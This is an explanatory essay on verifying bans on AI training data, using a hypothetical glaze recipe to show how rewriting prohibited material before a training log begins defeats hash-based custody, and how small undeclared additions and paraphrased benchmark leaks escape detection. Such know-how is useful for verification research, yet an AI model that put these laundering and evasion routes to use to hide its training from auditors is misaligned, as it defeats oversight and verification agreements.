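# Laundering Prohibited Knowledge Before Logged AI Training: Why Custody over Documents Is Not Custody over Information

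## What a log of training data proves

A training-data log is a developer's record of the files used to train an AI model, kept in a form that someone else can check. The idea is part of a wider literature on verifying AI agreements, in which a company or state promises to follow a rule and another party wants evidence that it did. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give the example of an agreement that requires training runs to use specific types of data. A rule can also forbid training on certain material. "Controlled knowledge" is the information that such a rule forbids, however it is worded.

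In a hypothetical case, two pottery firms agree that neither will train a model on the recipe for a glaze called Harbour Blue: 46 parts feldspar, 27 parts silica, 18 parts whiting and 9 parts kaolin, plus 2 parts cobalt carbonate, fired to 1,240 °C. The firm that claims to have kept the promise is the prover, and the firm that checks the claim is the verifier. The verifier relies on a record of the training data because examining a finished model cannot show that it lacks the knowledge. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that questioning a model reveals only some of its capabilities and that others can be hidden.

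### From collection to ingestion

Suppose a potter has posted the Harbour Blue recipe on a web forum. A crawler copies the page along with millions of others. Cleaning software removes menus, advertisements, duplicates and pages that look like junk. The developer may then rewrite what remains as summaries, translations or questions and answers. A person can do this, but a language model is faster. Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data. Finally, the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), groups them into batches and feeds these to the model. Ingestion is the point where the data enters this training pipeline and the log begins.

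Published designs put that first entry late. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that issues a signed "bill of materials" for a model. An engineer submits the finished dataset, the model and the training parameters through a secure interface. The system records fingerprints of them during the job, so a verifier can later compare any file with its recorded fingerprint. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger in more detail, starting with a commitment to the model's random starting parameters. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the software adds an entry with the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, some performance measurements and a commitment to the updated parameters. An auditor then checks that the document identifiers match the committed dataset, that the chain of entries is intact, that the first and last parameter commitments match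 the declared start and the released model, and that the measurements are consistent with the entries.

All four checks compare parts of the record with one another or with the model. The forum page, the cleaned page and whoever rewrote it come before the first entry, so an auditor could complete the whole procedure without learning that they existed. The ledger establishes document custody, meaning an unbroken, checkable record of which files the developer held and which it used in training. Laundering transforms controlled material before ingestion, so that the logged version no longer shows its source but still contains the knowledge.

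### Hashes and commitments

The fingerprints in these systems are hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit string from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Changing any part of a file gives an unrelated string. If the first firm writes "46.0 parts" where the forum page had "46 parts", the meaning is the same but the hashes are unrelated. Matching hashes are therefore strong evidence that two files are identical, but different hashes don't show whether two files differ in meaning.

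A commitment uses similar mathematics to fix a value now and reveal it later. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, give the two usual properties. A commitment is hiding, in that it discloses nothing about the value, and binding, in that the party who made it cannot feasibly swap in a different value afterwards. A sealed envelope in a notary's safe does roughly the same job. (A bare hash of a short text hides it poorly, since anyone can hash guesses until one matches, so practical schemes mix in a random number.)

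Two constructions extend this to large records. In a Merkle tree, software hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single "root" hash remains. The root commits the developer to the entire dataset. To show that one document belongs to a dataset of a billion, the prover supplies only about 30 intermediate hashes. A hash chain commits the developer to a sequence of events. Each new hash is computed from the previous hash and the new entry, so altering an early entry changes every hash that follows.

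### Proof-of-Training-Data

None of this ties the list of files to the model. A developer could commit to a clean dataset, train on another one and present the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model) as the product of the first. Choi and colleagues named this problem and made the first serious attempt to solve it. They define a Proof-of-Training-Data as a protocol that an honest prover passes with high probability and that a prover who reports a false dataset fails with high probability, even if the dishonest prover uses a great deal of computing power on the forgery.

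The prover hands over a training transcript containing the dataset, the code and settings of the run, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals anyway. The verifier could in principle repeat the run and compare the result, but that would take as much compute as the original training, and small random variations in hardware keep even two honest runs from ending in exactly the same weights. So the verifier uses tests that need less compute.

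The protocol begins before training does, with the random seed. Training needs random numbers in two places, to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data, and a cheat who can choose them has room to manoeuvre. It could start from weights close to those of a model it had already trained on forbidden data, or arrange batches that push the weights towards that model. Choi and colleagues remove the choice by computing the seed from the data:

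s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r )

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the data points, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the data order. Altering one bit of one document changes both, so a developer who has trained on a dirty dataset could find a clean one whose prescribed order fits the checkpoints only by guessing. The verifier can recompute s from the hashes alone. The argument that forgery is this hard depends on assumptions about neural networks that the paper sketches but does not prove.

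The next test uses memorization to check the reported order of training. A model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. Choi and colleagues score memorization as the average loss on held-out texts minus the loss on the text in question, and they found that this score jumps at the checkpoint just after the model has trained on the text, then fades. A verifier can sample 1% of the texts that the prover assigns to a segment (the stretch of training between two checkpoints) and see whether their scores rose more than those of texts drawn from the whole dataset. If the reported order were false, about half of the sample would rise more than the median text from the whole dataset. With 100 sampled texts, 65 or more would do so by chance about 0.2% of the time. A related calculation gives an upper estimate of how many declared texts the prover skipped.

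Retraining is the last resort and the most reliable test. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the segment on the declared data and measures how far the result is from the next reported checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The verifier retrains segments that fail the memorization checks or show an odd jump in the loss or in the size of the weight change. The verifier also picks some at random, because if a cheat added data to every segment, none would stand out.

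The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, which the team trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text while saving 18 checkpoints. They simulated four frauds:

- In a gluing attack the prover splices two runs together to conceal the early data of the second. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the segments before it.
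- Interpolation disguises that jump with invented checkpoints in between. The loss curve looked normal, but the invented checkpoints failed the memorization test.
- Subtraction means claiming more data than the prover used. Samples of 1% consistently separated honest segments from segments with even small amounts missing, though the estimate was loose on the smallest of the other models they tried, with 70 million parameters.
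- Addition means training on undeclared data as well. The team added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to a single segment, and the memorization test registered nothing.

The fraud that matters for a prohibition is training on data left out of the log. Memorization tests fail to catch it because the verifier cannot test for texts it has never seen. The extra data did show up as a spike in the weight change, and retraining confirmed it.

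The paper's best-known figure is that verification adds as little as 1.3% to the computation of a training run. This figure comes from measuring four sets of losses on 1% of the data, each of which takes a third of the computation of training on that data. It covers the seed and memorization tests but not retraining, which is the only test that catches additions and takes the most computation. In a run with 18 checkpoints, each segment the verifier retrains adds about 5.6% of the original training computation.

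Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a prover who adds a modest amount of data in a few segments will probably escape detection, so their method cannot yet catch copyright violations or planted backdoors. The Harbour Blue recipe might fill 500 tokens, or one part in 18 million of that GPT-2 run, though a model may not learn much from a single reading. The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run and data cannot be hashed before it exists. Choi and colleagues present the tests as a first proposal that others should try to break.

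### What has been built since

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address the weakness on additions. They argue that a convincing pattern of memorization on the declared data does not rule out undeclared data, and they move the checking into the training run. At every update, their software adds a signed record to an append-only chain, with fingerprints of the batch and of the model's state before and after. It replays a random selection of updates to confirm that the declared data and procedure produce the recorded change in state. The fingerprint of the weights is a projection onto fixed directions, designed so that an illicit change must either alter the fingerprint or change a great many weights at once, which makes a replay more likely to catch it.

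The tests covered models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and on the largest the overhead was at most 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory. A verifier can query the resulting record to check whether the developer used a particular sample or left it out. Enforcing a prohibition requires checking that samples were left out, which works only when the verifier has access to the training data as well as the model. The practical version also assumes, without mathematical proof, that the trainer cannot forge or take apart the scrambled program that signs the records.

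Other groups have tried to avoid showing the verifier anything confidential. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Garg and colleagues introduced the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training, and a later system called ZkAudit works in two steps. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later choose a function and request its result on the committed data and weights. Liu and Sharma consider such methods usually too slow to be practical, and cite a speed of just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters.

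One response, from Namazi and colleagues, is to link a model to an authorized dataset without proving each training step. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to that data. This suits a hospital that wants assurance that a model learned from its approved records. It is the wrong guarantee for the pottery firms, because a model exposed to permitted files could also have been exposed to Harbour Blue.

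Another response is to prove only fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) narrow the task further by training only small add-on matrices and keeping the rest of the model frozen. Their proof establishes that the released model was produced from a public starting model by the declared procedure, using batches drawn from a committed dataset. They report 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per training step, and under 200 milliseconds to verify the final proof. These figures come from a preprint about their own system and need independent confirmation.

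The design is still instructive because it covers more of the data's history than most. Each leaf of the Merkle tree combines an example with metadata on its source, its licence and the code that preprocessed it. This is a rudimentary form of lineage, the record of where a dataset came from and how it was transformed. The proof can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum number of examples in a given category. However, it counts labels that somebody has to assign, so a quota of zero for glaze recipes would not give the two firms the assurance they want. If the developer files the rewritten recipe under "craft history", the proof that the glaze category stayed empty is still valid. The proof also doesn't cover anything the frozen starting model learned about glazes before fine-tuning began.

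### The sentence a perfect log makes true

If the tests caught every addition, however small, the proofs added no overhead, and the record covered the run from random starting weights to finished model, the log would prove only that these files, and no others, produced these weights. That would still be useful, because it would expose a developer who trained on a secret second dataset and guarantee that a verifier who later inspected the contents was inspecting the right files.

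The agreement, however, requires that the training documents not contain the prohibited knowledge. Suppose the first firm rewrites the forum page as a short lesson for apprentices, deletes the page and submits the lesson for training. Every hash matches, the seed is correct, the memorization test confirms that the model trained on the lesson, and retraining reproduces the checkpoints. If the second firm searches the record for the forum page, it will correctly find that nobody trained on it. But the model has still trained on the proportions of feldspar and silica, and the log does not reveal this because it identifies documents rather than the information in them. Stronger protection against forgery would not have helped, because nothing was forged.

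### Data records in proposals for international agreements

Most of the policy literature has concentrated on false records. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors visit AI developers and audit their training transcripts, and they list doctored logs as one way to evade inspection. Hash chains and replays are a good defense against doctored logs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do, and that a verifier re-run part of the declared work in a facility both sides trust. They call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" and think that most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research. The three policy goals they work through are locating AI chips, ruling out very large training runs and confirming that safety evaluations are genuine, none of which restricts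 what the training data may contain.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to addressing the pottery firms' problem. It distinguishes verifying that a developer declared its work accurately from verifying that the declared work follows the rules, since a developer can truthfully report a dataset that contains prohibited material. A log serves the first task. The paper's methods target activity on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, so they cover a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data. They may not cover a rule about 100% of it, such as a ban on a particular piece of knowledge, because a violation could be too small to detect.

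For the second task, Baker and colleagues suggest, among other checks on content, that a prover trace the origin of a sample of its data. The prover could show where a text appears in a large public dataset, name the third party that supplied it or, for synthetic data, produce the program that generated it. They also recognize that someone can plant a message in a public dataset, a supplier can collude, and someone can write a program to generate synthetic data with malicious intent. In that last case, the verifier may need a further round of auditing for the program and the data behind it.

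## Why tracking documents does not track information

A hash identifies one string of characters, but many different strings can express the recipe that the pottery firms' agreement forbids. Suppose the page on Harbour Blue has 20 places where its writer could have chosen between two equivalent wordings, such as "whiting" and "calcium carbonate". Those choices allow 2²⁰ versions of the page, or about a million, each with its own hash. With 200 such places there are about 10⁶⁰ versions, more than any computer could list. Reordering the sentences or translating the page would add still more.

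A verifier cannot enforce the agreement with a list of forbidden hashes. The list would catch exact copies, and some near-copies if software first standardized spacing, capitalization and number formats, so that "46.0 parts" and "46 parts" became the same string. But it would still miss a German translation of an English page. Recognizing the recipe in any wording requires interpreting the text, which a hash function cannot do.

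### Measuring what a rewrite keeps

Some rewrites keep the whole recipe, while others lose most of it. The difference is easy to count in a simplified Harbour Blue with only four secret settings: the feldspar (40 to 55 parts), the silica (20 to 35 parts), the cobalt carbonate (half a part to 8 parts, in half-part steps) and the firing temperature (1,150 to 1,300 °C, in steps of 10). Every potter in the example knows that whiting and kaolin make up the rest of the hundred parts in a ratio of two to one. Each secret setting has 16 equally likely values.

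A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Four such answers identify one value out of 16, so each setting contains 4 bits and the recipe's four settings contain 16. There are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible recipes, and the forum page narrows them to one.

| Text that enters the log | Recipes still possible | Information about the recipe | Same hash as the forum page? |
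|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 16 bits | Yes |
| Faithful German translation | 1 | 16 bits | No |
| Summary that gives only the cobalt and the temperature | 256 | 8 bits | No |
| Remark that the feldspar is between 44 and 47 parts | 16,384 | 2 bits | No |
| Remark that Harbour Blue is popular | 65,536 | 0 bits | No |

Every text except the exact copy has a new hash, whether it keeps the entire recipe or none of it. Losing part of the recipe can also matter less than it seems to. Someone with the 8-bit summary has 256 candidates left, and a patient potter could fire a test tile for each.

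Information theory has a general measure for the third column, called mutual information. Let S be the secret recipe and D a document. The mutual information between them is a reader's uncertainty about S before reading D, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S; D) = U(S) − U(S | D)

The vertical bar means "given". Uncertainty, which textbooks call entropy, is U(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability of recipe s and the sum runs over all possible recipes. For n equally likely recipes, this equals log₂ n. The reader has log₂ 65,536 = 16 bits of uncertainty before reading the two-setting summary and log₂ 256 = 8 bits afterwards, so the summary carries 8 bits of information.

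Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could infer, and a model in training may learn much less. The random seed in the protocol of Choi and colleagues includes a 32-bit number that the developer picks. That number could encode the 16-bit recipe twice, but no model would learn the recipe from its seed. Mutual information also treats all bits alike, even if the potter took ten years to find the feldspar figure and an afternoon to find the temperature.

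### The data processing inequality

Now let R be a rewrite of D, and suppose that the rewriter has no access to the recipe except through D. The data processing inequality states that

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; D)

so the rewrite cannot carry more information about the recipe than the document did. Lecture notes by Xie for a course at Duke University include a short proof. One can split the information that D and R jointly carry about S in two ways:

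I(S; D, R) = I(S; R) + I(S; D | R) = I(S; D) + I(S; R | D)

The last term is zero because someone who already has D learns nothing more about the recipe from a text that depends on the recipe only through D. Since I(S; D | R) cannot be negative, I(S; R) is at most I(S; D).

Under this inequality, a writer who has seen only the two-setting summary has to guess the feldspar and the silica, and a guess is right one time in 256. A complete training log is useful for the same reason. If a run starts from random weights, and the log covers all the files, code and settings that shaped it, the finished model cannot carry more information about the recipe than those logged items do. A verifier who could show that the logged items carry none would know that the model carries none either, without questioning it.

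However, the inequality only limits how much information a rewrite can keep. For a rewrite of the forum page, that limit is all 16 bits, so the rewrite may have lost nothing. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016), a transformation reaches the limit if the new version contains everything in the old one that bears on the quantity of interest, which is true of any one-to-one transformation. A faithful translation also reaches it, since a reader can recover all four settings from the translation. Ten translations in a row could keep all 16 bits. A developer who shows that a text went through many processing steps has therefore given the verifier no reason to think that less of the recipe remains.

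The condition on the rewriter is also easy to break. A language model that learned from the web may have read the forum page itself, and it could then expand an 8-bit summary into the full recipe. No theorem fails in that case. The model is a second route from the recipe to the rewrite, and the ceiling now depends on what the model has read as well as on the summary. (Counting one document at a time can mislead as well, because texts that carry nothing separately may carry something jointly.)

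### Labels that follow the information

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when customers began to run other people's programs on confidential data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop such a program from passing the data to the program's owner. He pointed out that if the program computes a wrong answer, the customer has the answer as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

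Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, attached restrictions to information instead of relying on control over access to files. In her model every file, program variable or user has a security class, and a flow relation, written →, specifies which classes may flow into which. Information flows from one object to another whenever it affects the other's value, a definition that covers translating as readily as copying. When a process computes a result from several inputs, the result belongs to the "join" of their classes, written ⊕, which is the lowest class that all of them may flow into. Writing a result computed from a₁ to aₙ into a file b is secure only if

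class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

If a database holds medical and financial records, for example, a result that combines the two may go only into files with both labels.

Denning derived the join from a requirement of consistency. If a system refused to copy a into c but allowed c := a + b, anyone could obtain the copy by running the addition with b = 0. The same reasoning makes flows transitive, so if information may pass from A to B and from B to C, it may pass from A to C. If there are finitely many classes, including a lowest class whose information may flow anywhere, these rules arrange the classes in a lattice. In a lattice, any two classes have a unique lowest class above both and a unique highest class below both.

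Two classes, "open" and "restricted", are enough for the pottery firms. The forum page is restricted. The apprentices' lesson gets the join of the classes of the page and whatever else the writer used, so the lesson and any translation of it are restricted too. If the training set has the fixed class "open", the system refuses the lesson without comparing any hashes. Some laws and some data management tools apply a source's restrictions to its derivatives on the same principle.

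The labels are coarse because they don't measure how much information a text takes from a restricted source. The remark that Harbour Blue is popular becomes restricted if its writer took it from the forum page. If a language model had ever trained on that page, everything it wrote afterwards would get the label, even text unrelated to the page.

### Flows without copying

Denning considered the main difficulty to be detecting every operation that causes a flow, since some flows involve no copying. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrate this with two statements, where x is either 0 or 1:

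y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0

At the end y equals x, although neither statement copies x into y. If x is 1, the second assignment does not run, and an observer learns the value of x from that. This is an implicit flow. In an explicit flow, such as y := x, the program transfers the value directly. Denning found that ADEPT-50, a security system of the period, failed to raise a file's label when information reached the file only implicitly.

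People who prepare training data also cause implicit flows. Suppose potters have posted 16 guesses at the feldspar figure, one for each possible value, and an editor who knows the recipe deletes the 15 wrong ones. She has copied nothing from the restricted page, and the remaining post's hash matches a file in a public dataset, but her choice of that post conveys 4 bits of information about the recipe. The post would pass the check that Baker and colleagues suggest, in which a prover traces samples of its data to public sources.

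No automatic check can identify implicit flows exactly. Denning and Denning show that a procedure for deciding whether a program ever causes a forbidden flow could also decide whether an arbitrary program eventually halts, which no procedure can do. Their method examines a program's text before the program runs and rejects it if the text specifies a forbidden flow, even on a path that no execution can take. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing flows among the program's variables and files. The method can't be applied to an editor's judgment, which is not written down as a program.

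### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, removing the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the output that each member of the second group sees unchanged. According to SRI, where the theory originated, it has given military multilevel security a formal basis.

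In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands describe a version for programs, which requires that the publicly visible output stay the same when the secret input changes and the public inputs do not. For Harbour Blue, this means data preparation must produce the same training set, character for character, whichever of the 65,536 recipes the potter had posted. A training set that meets this standard carries 0 bits of information about the recipe. The training set made by the editor who deleted the wrong guesses does not meet it, because a different post would have remained if the recipe had been different.

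With a fully automatic pipeline, a verifier could try the test by changing the recipe at the start and comparing the results. Any difference caused by the change would reveal a flow, though a few matching results would not prove that there is none. The verifier can't do the same with people, because an editor can't forget a page on demand. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, re-examined noninterference and concluded that treating causes properly requires counting programs as inputs to the system. A rewriting model in the pipeline is such an input, so the verifier would also have to ask what information about glazes the model already contained.

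### Deliberate release

Noninterference is often too strict a requirement. Even when a password checker rejects a guess, it reveals that the guess was wrong. The pottery firms might likewise be content for a model to contain the fact that Harbour Blue needs 1,240 °C, because that helps people use their kilns safely. Releasing part of a secret on purpose is called declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands classify rules for it by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

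One way to specify what a system releases is to divide the possible secrets into groups whose members an observer cannot tell apart. If the secret is one of 65,536 recipes, releasing nothing leaves them all in a single group. Releasing the temperature divides them into 16 groups of 4,096, and releasing everything puts each recipe in its own group. On this account, releasing a secret is equivalent to releasing a one-to-one function of it, because both produce the same groups.

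Sabelfeld and Sands also propose that a definition of security should classify a program the same way after any transformation that preserves its meaning, a principle they call semantic consistency. The corresponding test for documents is whether a rule treats two documents with the same meaning alike. A list of forbidden hashes fails this test because it excludes the English page and admits the German one.

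A rule about what information may be released can fail if it doesn't specify who controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may record at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. They describe an attacker who can choose the digits as laundering the number, because the attacker can ask for different ones each time and soon have them all.

### Every channel has to be inside the system

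All of these results depend on where the researchers drew the boundary of the system. Goguen and Meseguer assume that everything users learn from the system passes through the output they model. They acknowledge that users can presumably get information in other ways, but don't try to describe them. They also don't address whether users can infer forbidden facts from permitted ones. Denning excludes covert channels, which are paths that nobody intended for communication, such as a program's effect on how busy the machine is. Denning and Denning also say that their certification method can't cover these channels.

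The boundary of the monitored system matters because an unmonitored channel can carry any amount of information. A verifier can bound the flow from a source to an output only if every channel between them is inside that boundary. Lampson concluded that the trusted software in charge of a machine must enumerate and block every possible channel, but he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

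For training data, the source is the forum page, the output is the training set, and every channel between them comes before the log begins. Even careful monitoring after ingestion therefore cannot limit how much of the recipe got in beforehand.

Starting the record at the crawler would help, but more parties would then need monitoring. Lampson's rule is that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. By the same reasoning, if a developer sends pages to a contractor for cleaning, the contractor and any model it uses must also be monitored. Monitoring could in principle include human workers, since Goguen and Meseguer intended their theory to cover systems that are partly or entirely manual, but the verifier would need an account of what those people read as well as what they wrote.

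### Why custody works for secret papers

Governments and companies protect secrets by tracking paper. They number the copies, lock them in safes and record who signs them out, without modelling every flow of information. It might seem that custody over documents should work for training data as well.

Custody over papers does not stop a reader from remembering them. Harbour Blue can be reduced to four numbers, which anyone could memorize on the way back to the safe. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* makes a similar point about computers, that a malicious user with a high clearance does not need a covert channel to compromise secret data. Custody does limit how many people can read the papers. The owner can vet those people, forbid them to repeat what they read, and question them if the secret gets out. The sign-out sheet is useful mainly as a list of people who could have restated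 the contents.

Custody over documents works while few people can read and restate them. For training data, that condition fails in two common situations. First, the material may already be public, and nobody can vet or question all the readers of a forum page without a list of who they are. Second, restating text now takes much less work. A disloyal clerk with a typewriter could paraphrase a few pages in an evening, but a language model can rewrite a whole archive, and a developer needs only one employee with access to both the archive and the model.

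The custodian's interests can differ too. The owner of a secret paper normally wants to keep it secret, but a developer bound by an agreement may want a model that knows how to make the glaze, and the developer also keeps the log. The agreement forbids only training on the page, so it need not stop employees from reading it. Denning's model separates the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. A sign-out sheet controls access, which is not enough when the person who may read the page also prepares the training data.

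Physical custody can still protect a recipe that exists only on a sheet in the second firm's safe. If the first firm's staff and models have never had access to the sheet or to anything derived from it, they have nothing to rewrite, and the second firm can check this in its own records of who opened the safe. Those records lose most of their value once someone posts the recipe on a forum.

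## Rewriting and summarizing

How much of the Harbour Blue recipe survives a rewrite depends on the kind of rewriting.

A paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the content. If "Weigh out 46 parts of feldspar" becomes "feldspar makes up 46 parts of the mix", and the rest of the recipe is reworded the same way, the new text still gives the four proportions, the cobalt and the firing temperature. It loses the potter's phrasing, spelling mistakes and sentence order, which a program uses to detect copied passages but nobody needs to mix the glaze.

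A change of genre puts more at risk, because the content has to fit the new form. If somebody turns the page into a ballad with forty-six of feldspar, twice nine of whiting, nine of clay and silica to make up the hundred, the number 27 isn't in the song, but any listener can find it by subtraction. If the temperature was left out because it didn't fit the metre, however, it is lost. Some genres add useful material. The lesson for apprentices might explain that the cobalt gives the blue, which the forum page left unexplained.

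A summary omits detail by design. It might list Harbour Blue as about 45 parts feldspar, 25 silica, 20 whiting and 10 kaolin, with a little cobalt. A potter might still get a similar blue from those rounded figures, so an agreement that forbids training on "the recipe" would have to specify how close to the original a version must be to count.

### An ordinary step in preparing data

Developers rewrite training text for reasons unrelated to evasion. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, uses more good writing than the web easily supplies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in *Physics of Language Models* that models learn facts better from varied wording, so they advised the industry to have small models rewrite pretraining data.

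*From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for mobile phones, calls rephrasing standard practice. The model's developers took 83.93 billion tokens of text they had judged educationally poor and used another model to rewrite each document as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog. The rewritten text came to 73.33 billion tokens, about 13% fewer, and the developers think the rewriting probably left out repetitive, colloquial and uneducational content. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on better originals.

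Other projects shorten more heavily. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a model to rewrite web documents as Wikipedia-style articles, with several versions of each. The articles averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source dataset averaged 1,243. These averages do not show how much of a recipe would survive. The Harbour Blue figures fit on one line, so a page of forum chatter could lose half its length and still contain them.

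Rewriting can produce large volumes of training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares combinations of rewriting instructions, rewriting models and source texts by training a new model on the output of each, and uses the best combination to make a dataset of 486 billion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a whole training corpus derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. According to that paper, many leading AI companies have begun to build their own synthetic datasets, none of which are public.

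Developers also want their rewriters to be accurate. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rewards the rewriting model partly for staying faithful to the source document. An honest developer and a launderer therefore want much the same from a rewriter, and a model-written lesson about glazes in a training log is nothing unusual to a verifier. The developer may not know where the lesson came from. If the crawler collected the forum page, and the software rewrote everything and logged only the output, the recipe entered training without anyone intending it.

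### Rephrased exam questions

Benchmarks, sets of test questions used to compare models, can measure how much knowledge survives a rewrite, because the answers are known and a model's score shows how many survived. Developers also have a reason to keep benchmark questions out of training data, since a model that has seen them gets a misleading score. They usually check by string matching. GPT-3's developers counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination, and GPT-4's developers looked for 50 shared characters.

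Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were the first to show clearly that rewriting defeats such checks, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword the questions in three benchmarks, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (programming exercises). In one arithmetic problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the answer stayed the same, and string matching did not catch the new version. The team then fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

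| Benchmark | Score before (%) | After training on reworded questions (%) | After training on the real questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

Yang and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those of GPT-4, a far larger model that scored 67.0 on HumanEval. The last two columns matter more for a verifier. The reworded questions produced roughly 70% of the gain from the real questions on MMLU and HumanEval, and 93% on GSM8K. This comparison is a little uneven because the models saw five worked examples before the first MMLU and GSM8K tests and none before the later ones. Translated questions also raised scores.

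The models were trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times, which no web crawl would cause by accident. But Yang and colleagues also searched public training sets for text with similar meaning, and found overlaps with 8% to 18% of HumanEval in sets such as RedPajama and StarCoder-Data. They also found reworded HumanEval exercises in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5.

Later work has found the same thing on a larger scale. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering all the data from its later training stages and 1% of its pretraining data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", which are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. Although Olmo's developers had already run a standard check, the search found at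 least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in a benchmark from the programming contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The researchers then tried published checking methods on the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

The MBPP figure probably reflects how common such exercises are more than leaked questions. A training example counts as a duplicate if it poses a more general task that includes the test problem, and exercises such as flattening a nested list turn up wherever people teach Python. The search still shows that a string check can leave most of the equivalent material in place when nobody is trying to hide anything.

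Spiesberger and colleagues also measured what models learned from duplicates by training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, and exact copies did no better. When they mixed rewordings into other training data at their estimated natural rate of 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on questions whose rewordings the model had not seen still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that were merely similar to the questions barely changed the score. The effect was weaker elsewhere. On MBPP, rewordings added only 2 points on the questions they came from and 7 on the others. Gains on unseen questions suggest that the models partly learned how a type of problem works, but a model can't infer Harbour Blue's proportions from other glazes in that way.

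Training on leaked questions can also raise scores on paraphrases of them. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) trained four small models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions and tested them on paraphrases the models had never seen. Relative to questions that had not been leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on the paraphrases. The paper estimates that 76% of the gain was independent of the wording, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 113%. In these experiments, an auditor who looked for a leak by comparing a model's scores on published and reworded questions would have missed most of the gain. For one of the four models, the difference between those scores had the wrong sign.

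### Looking for laundered text in a finished model

A copyright holder may suspect that a company trained a model on their articles but have no access to the training data. The usual test, a form of membership inference, checks whether the model's loss on the articles is unusually low, as it tends to be on texts it was trained on.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, studied how well these tests work when the company rewrites the articles before training on them. They had GPT-4o rewrite 200 Wikipedia texts in a lyrical style with vivid imagery. They fine-tuned Llama-2, an openly available model from Meta, on half of the rewritten texts and held out the other half for comparison. Then they queried the model with the original articles, as a copyright holder would.

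They scored each detector by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of training texts that a detector catches against the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals a probability:

AUC = P(training text looks more suspicious than other text) + ½ P(tie)

Here one text comes at random from each group. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

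The loss-based detector reached an AUC of 1.000 when Llama-2 had trained on the original articles, but 0.539 when the model had trained on the lyrical versions. With 100 texts in each group, chance alone often moves the AUC by 0.04, so 0.539 is hard to distinguish from guessing. Four other detectors fell from at least 0.971 to between 0.521 and 0.603. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of texts not used in training, the loss-based detector caught every training text before the rewriting and 4% afterwards.

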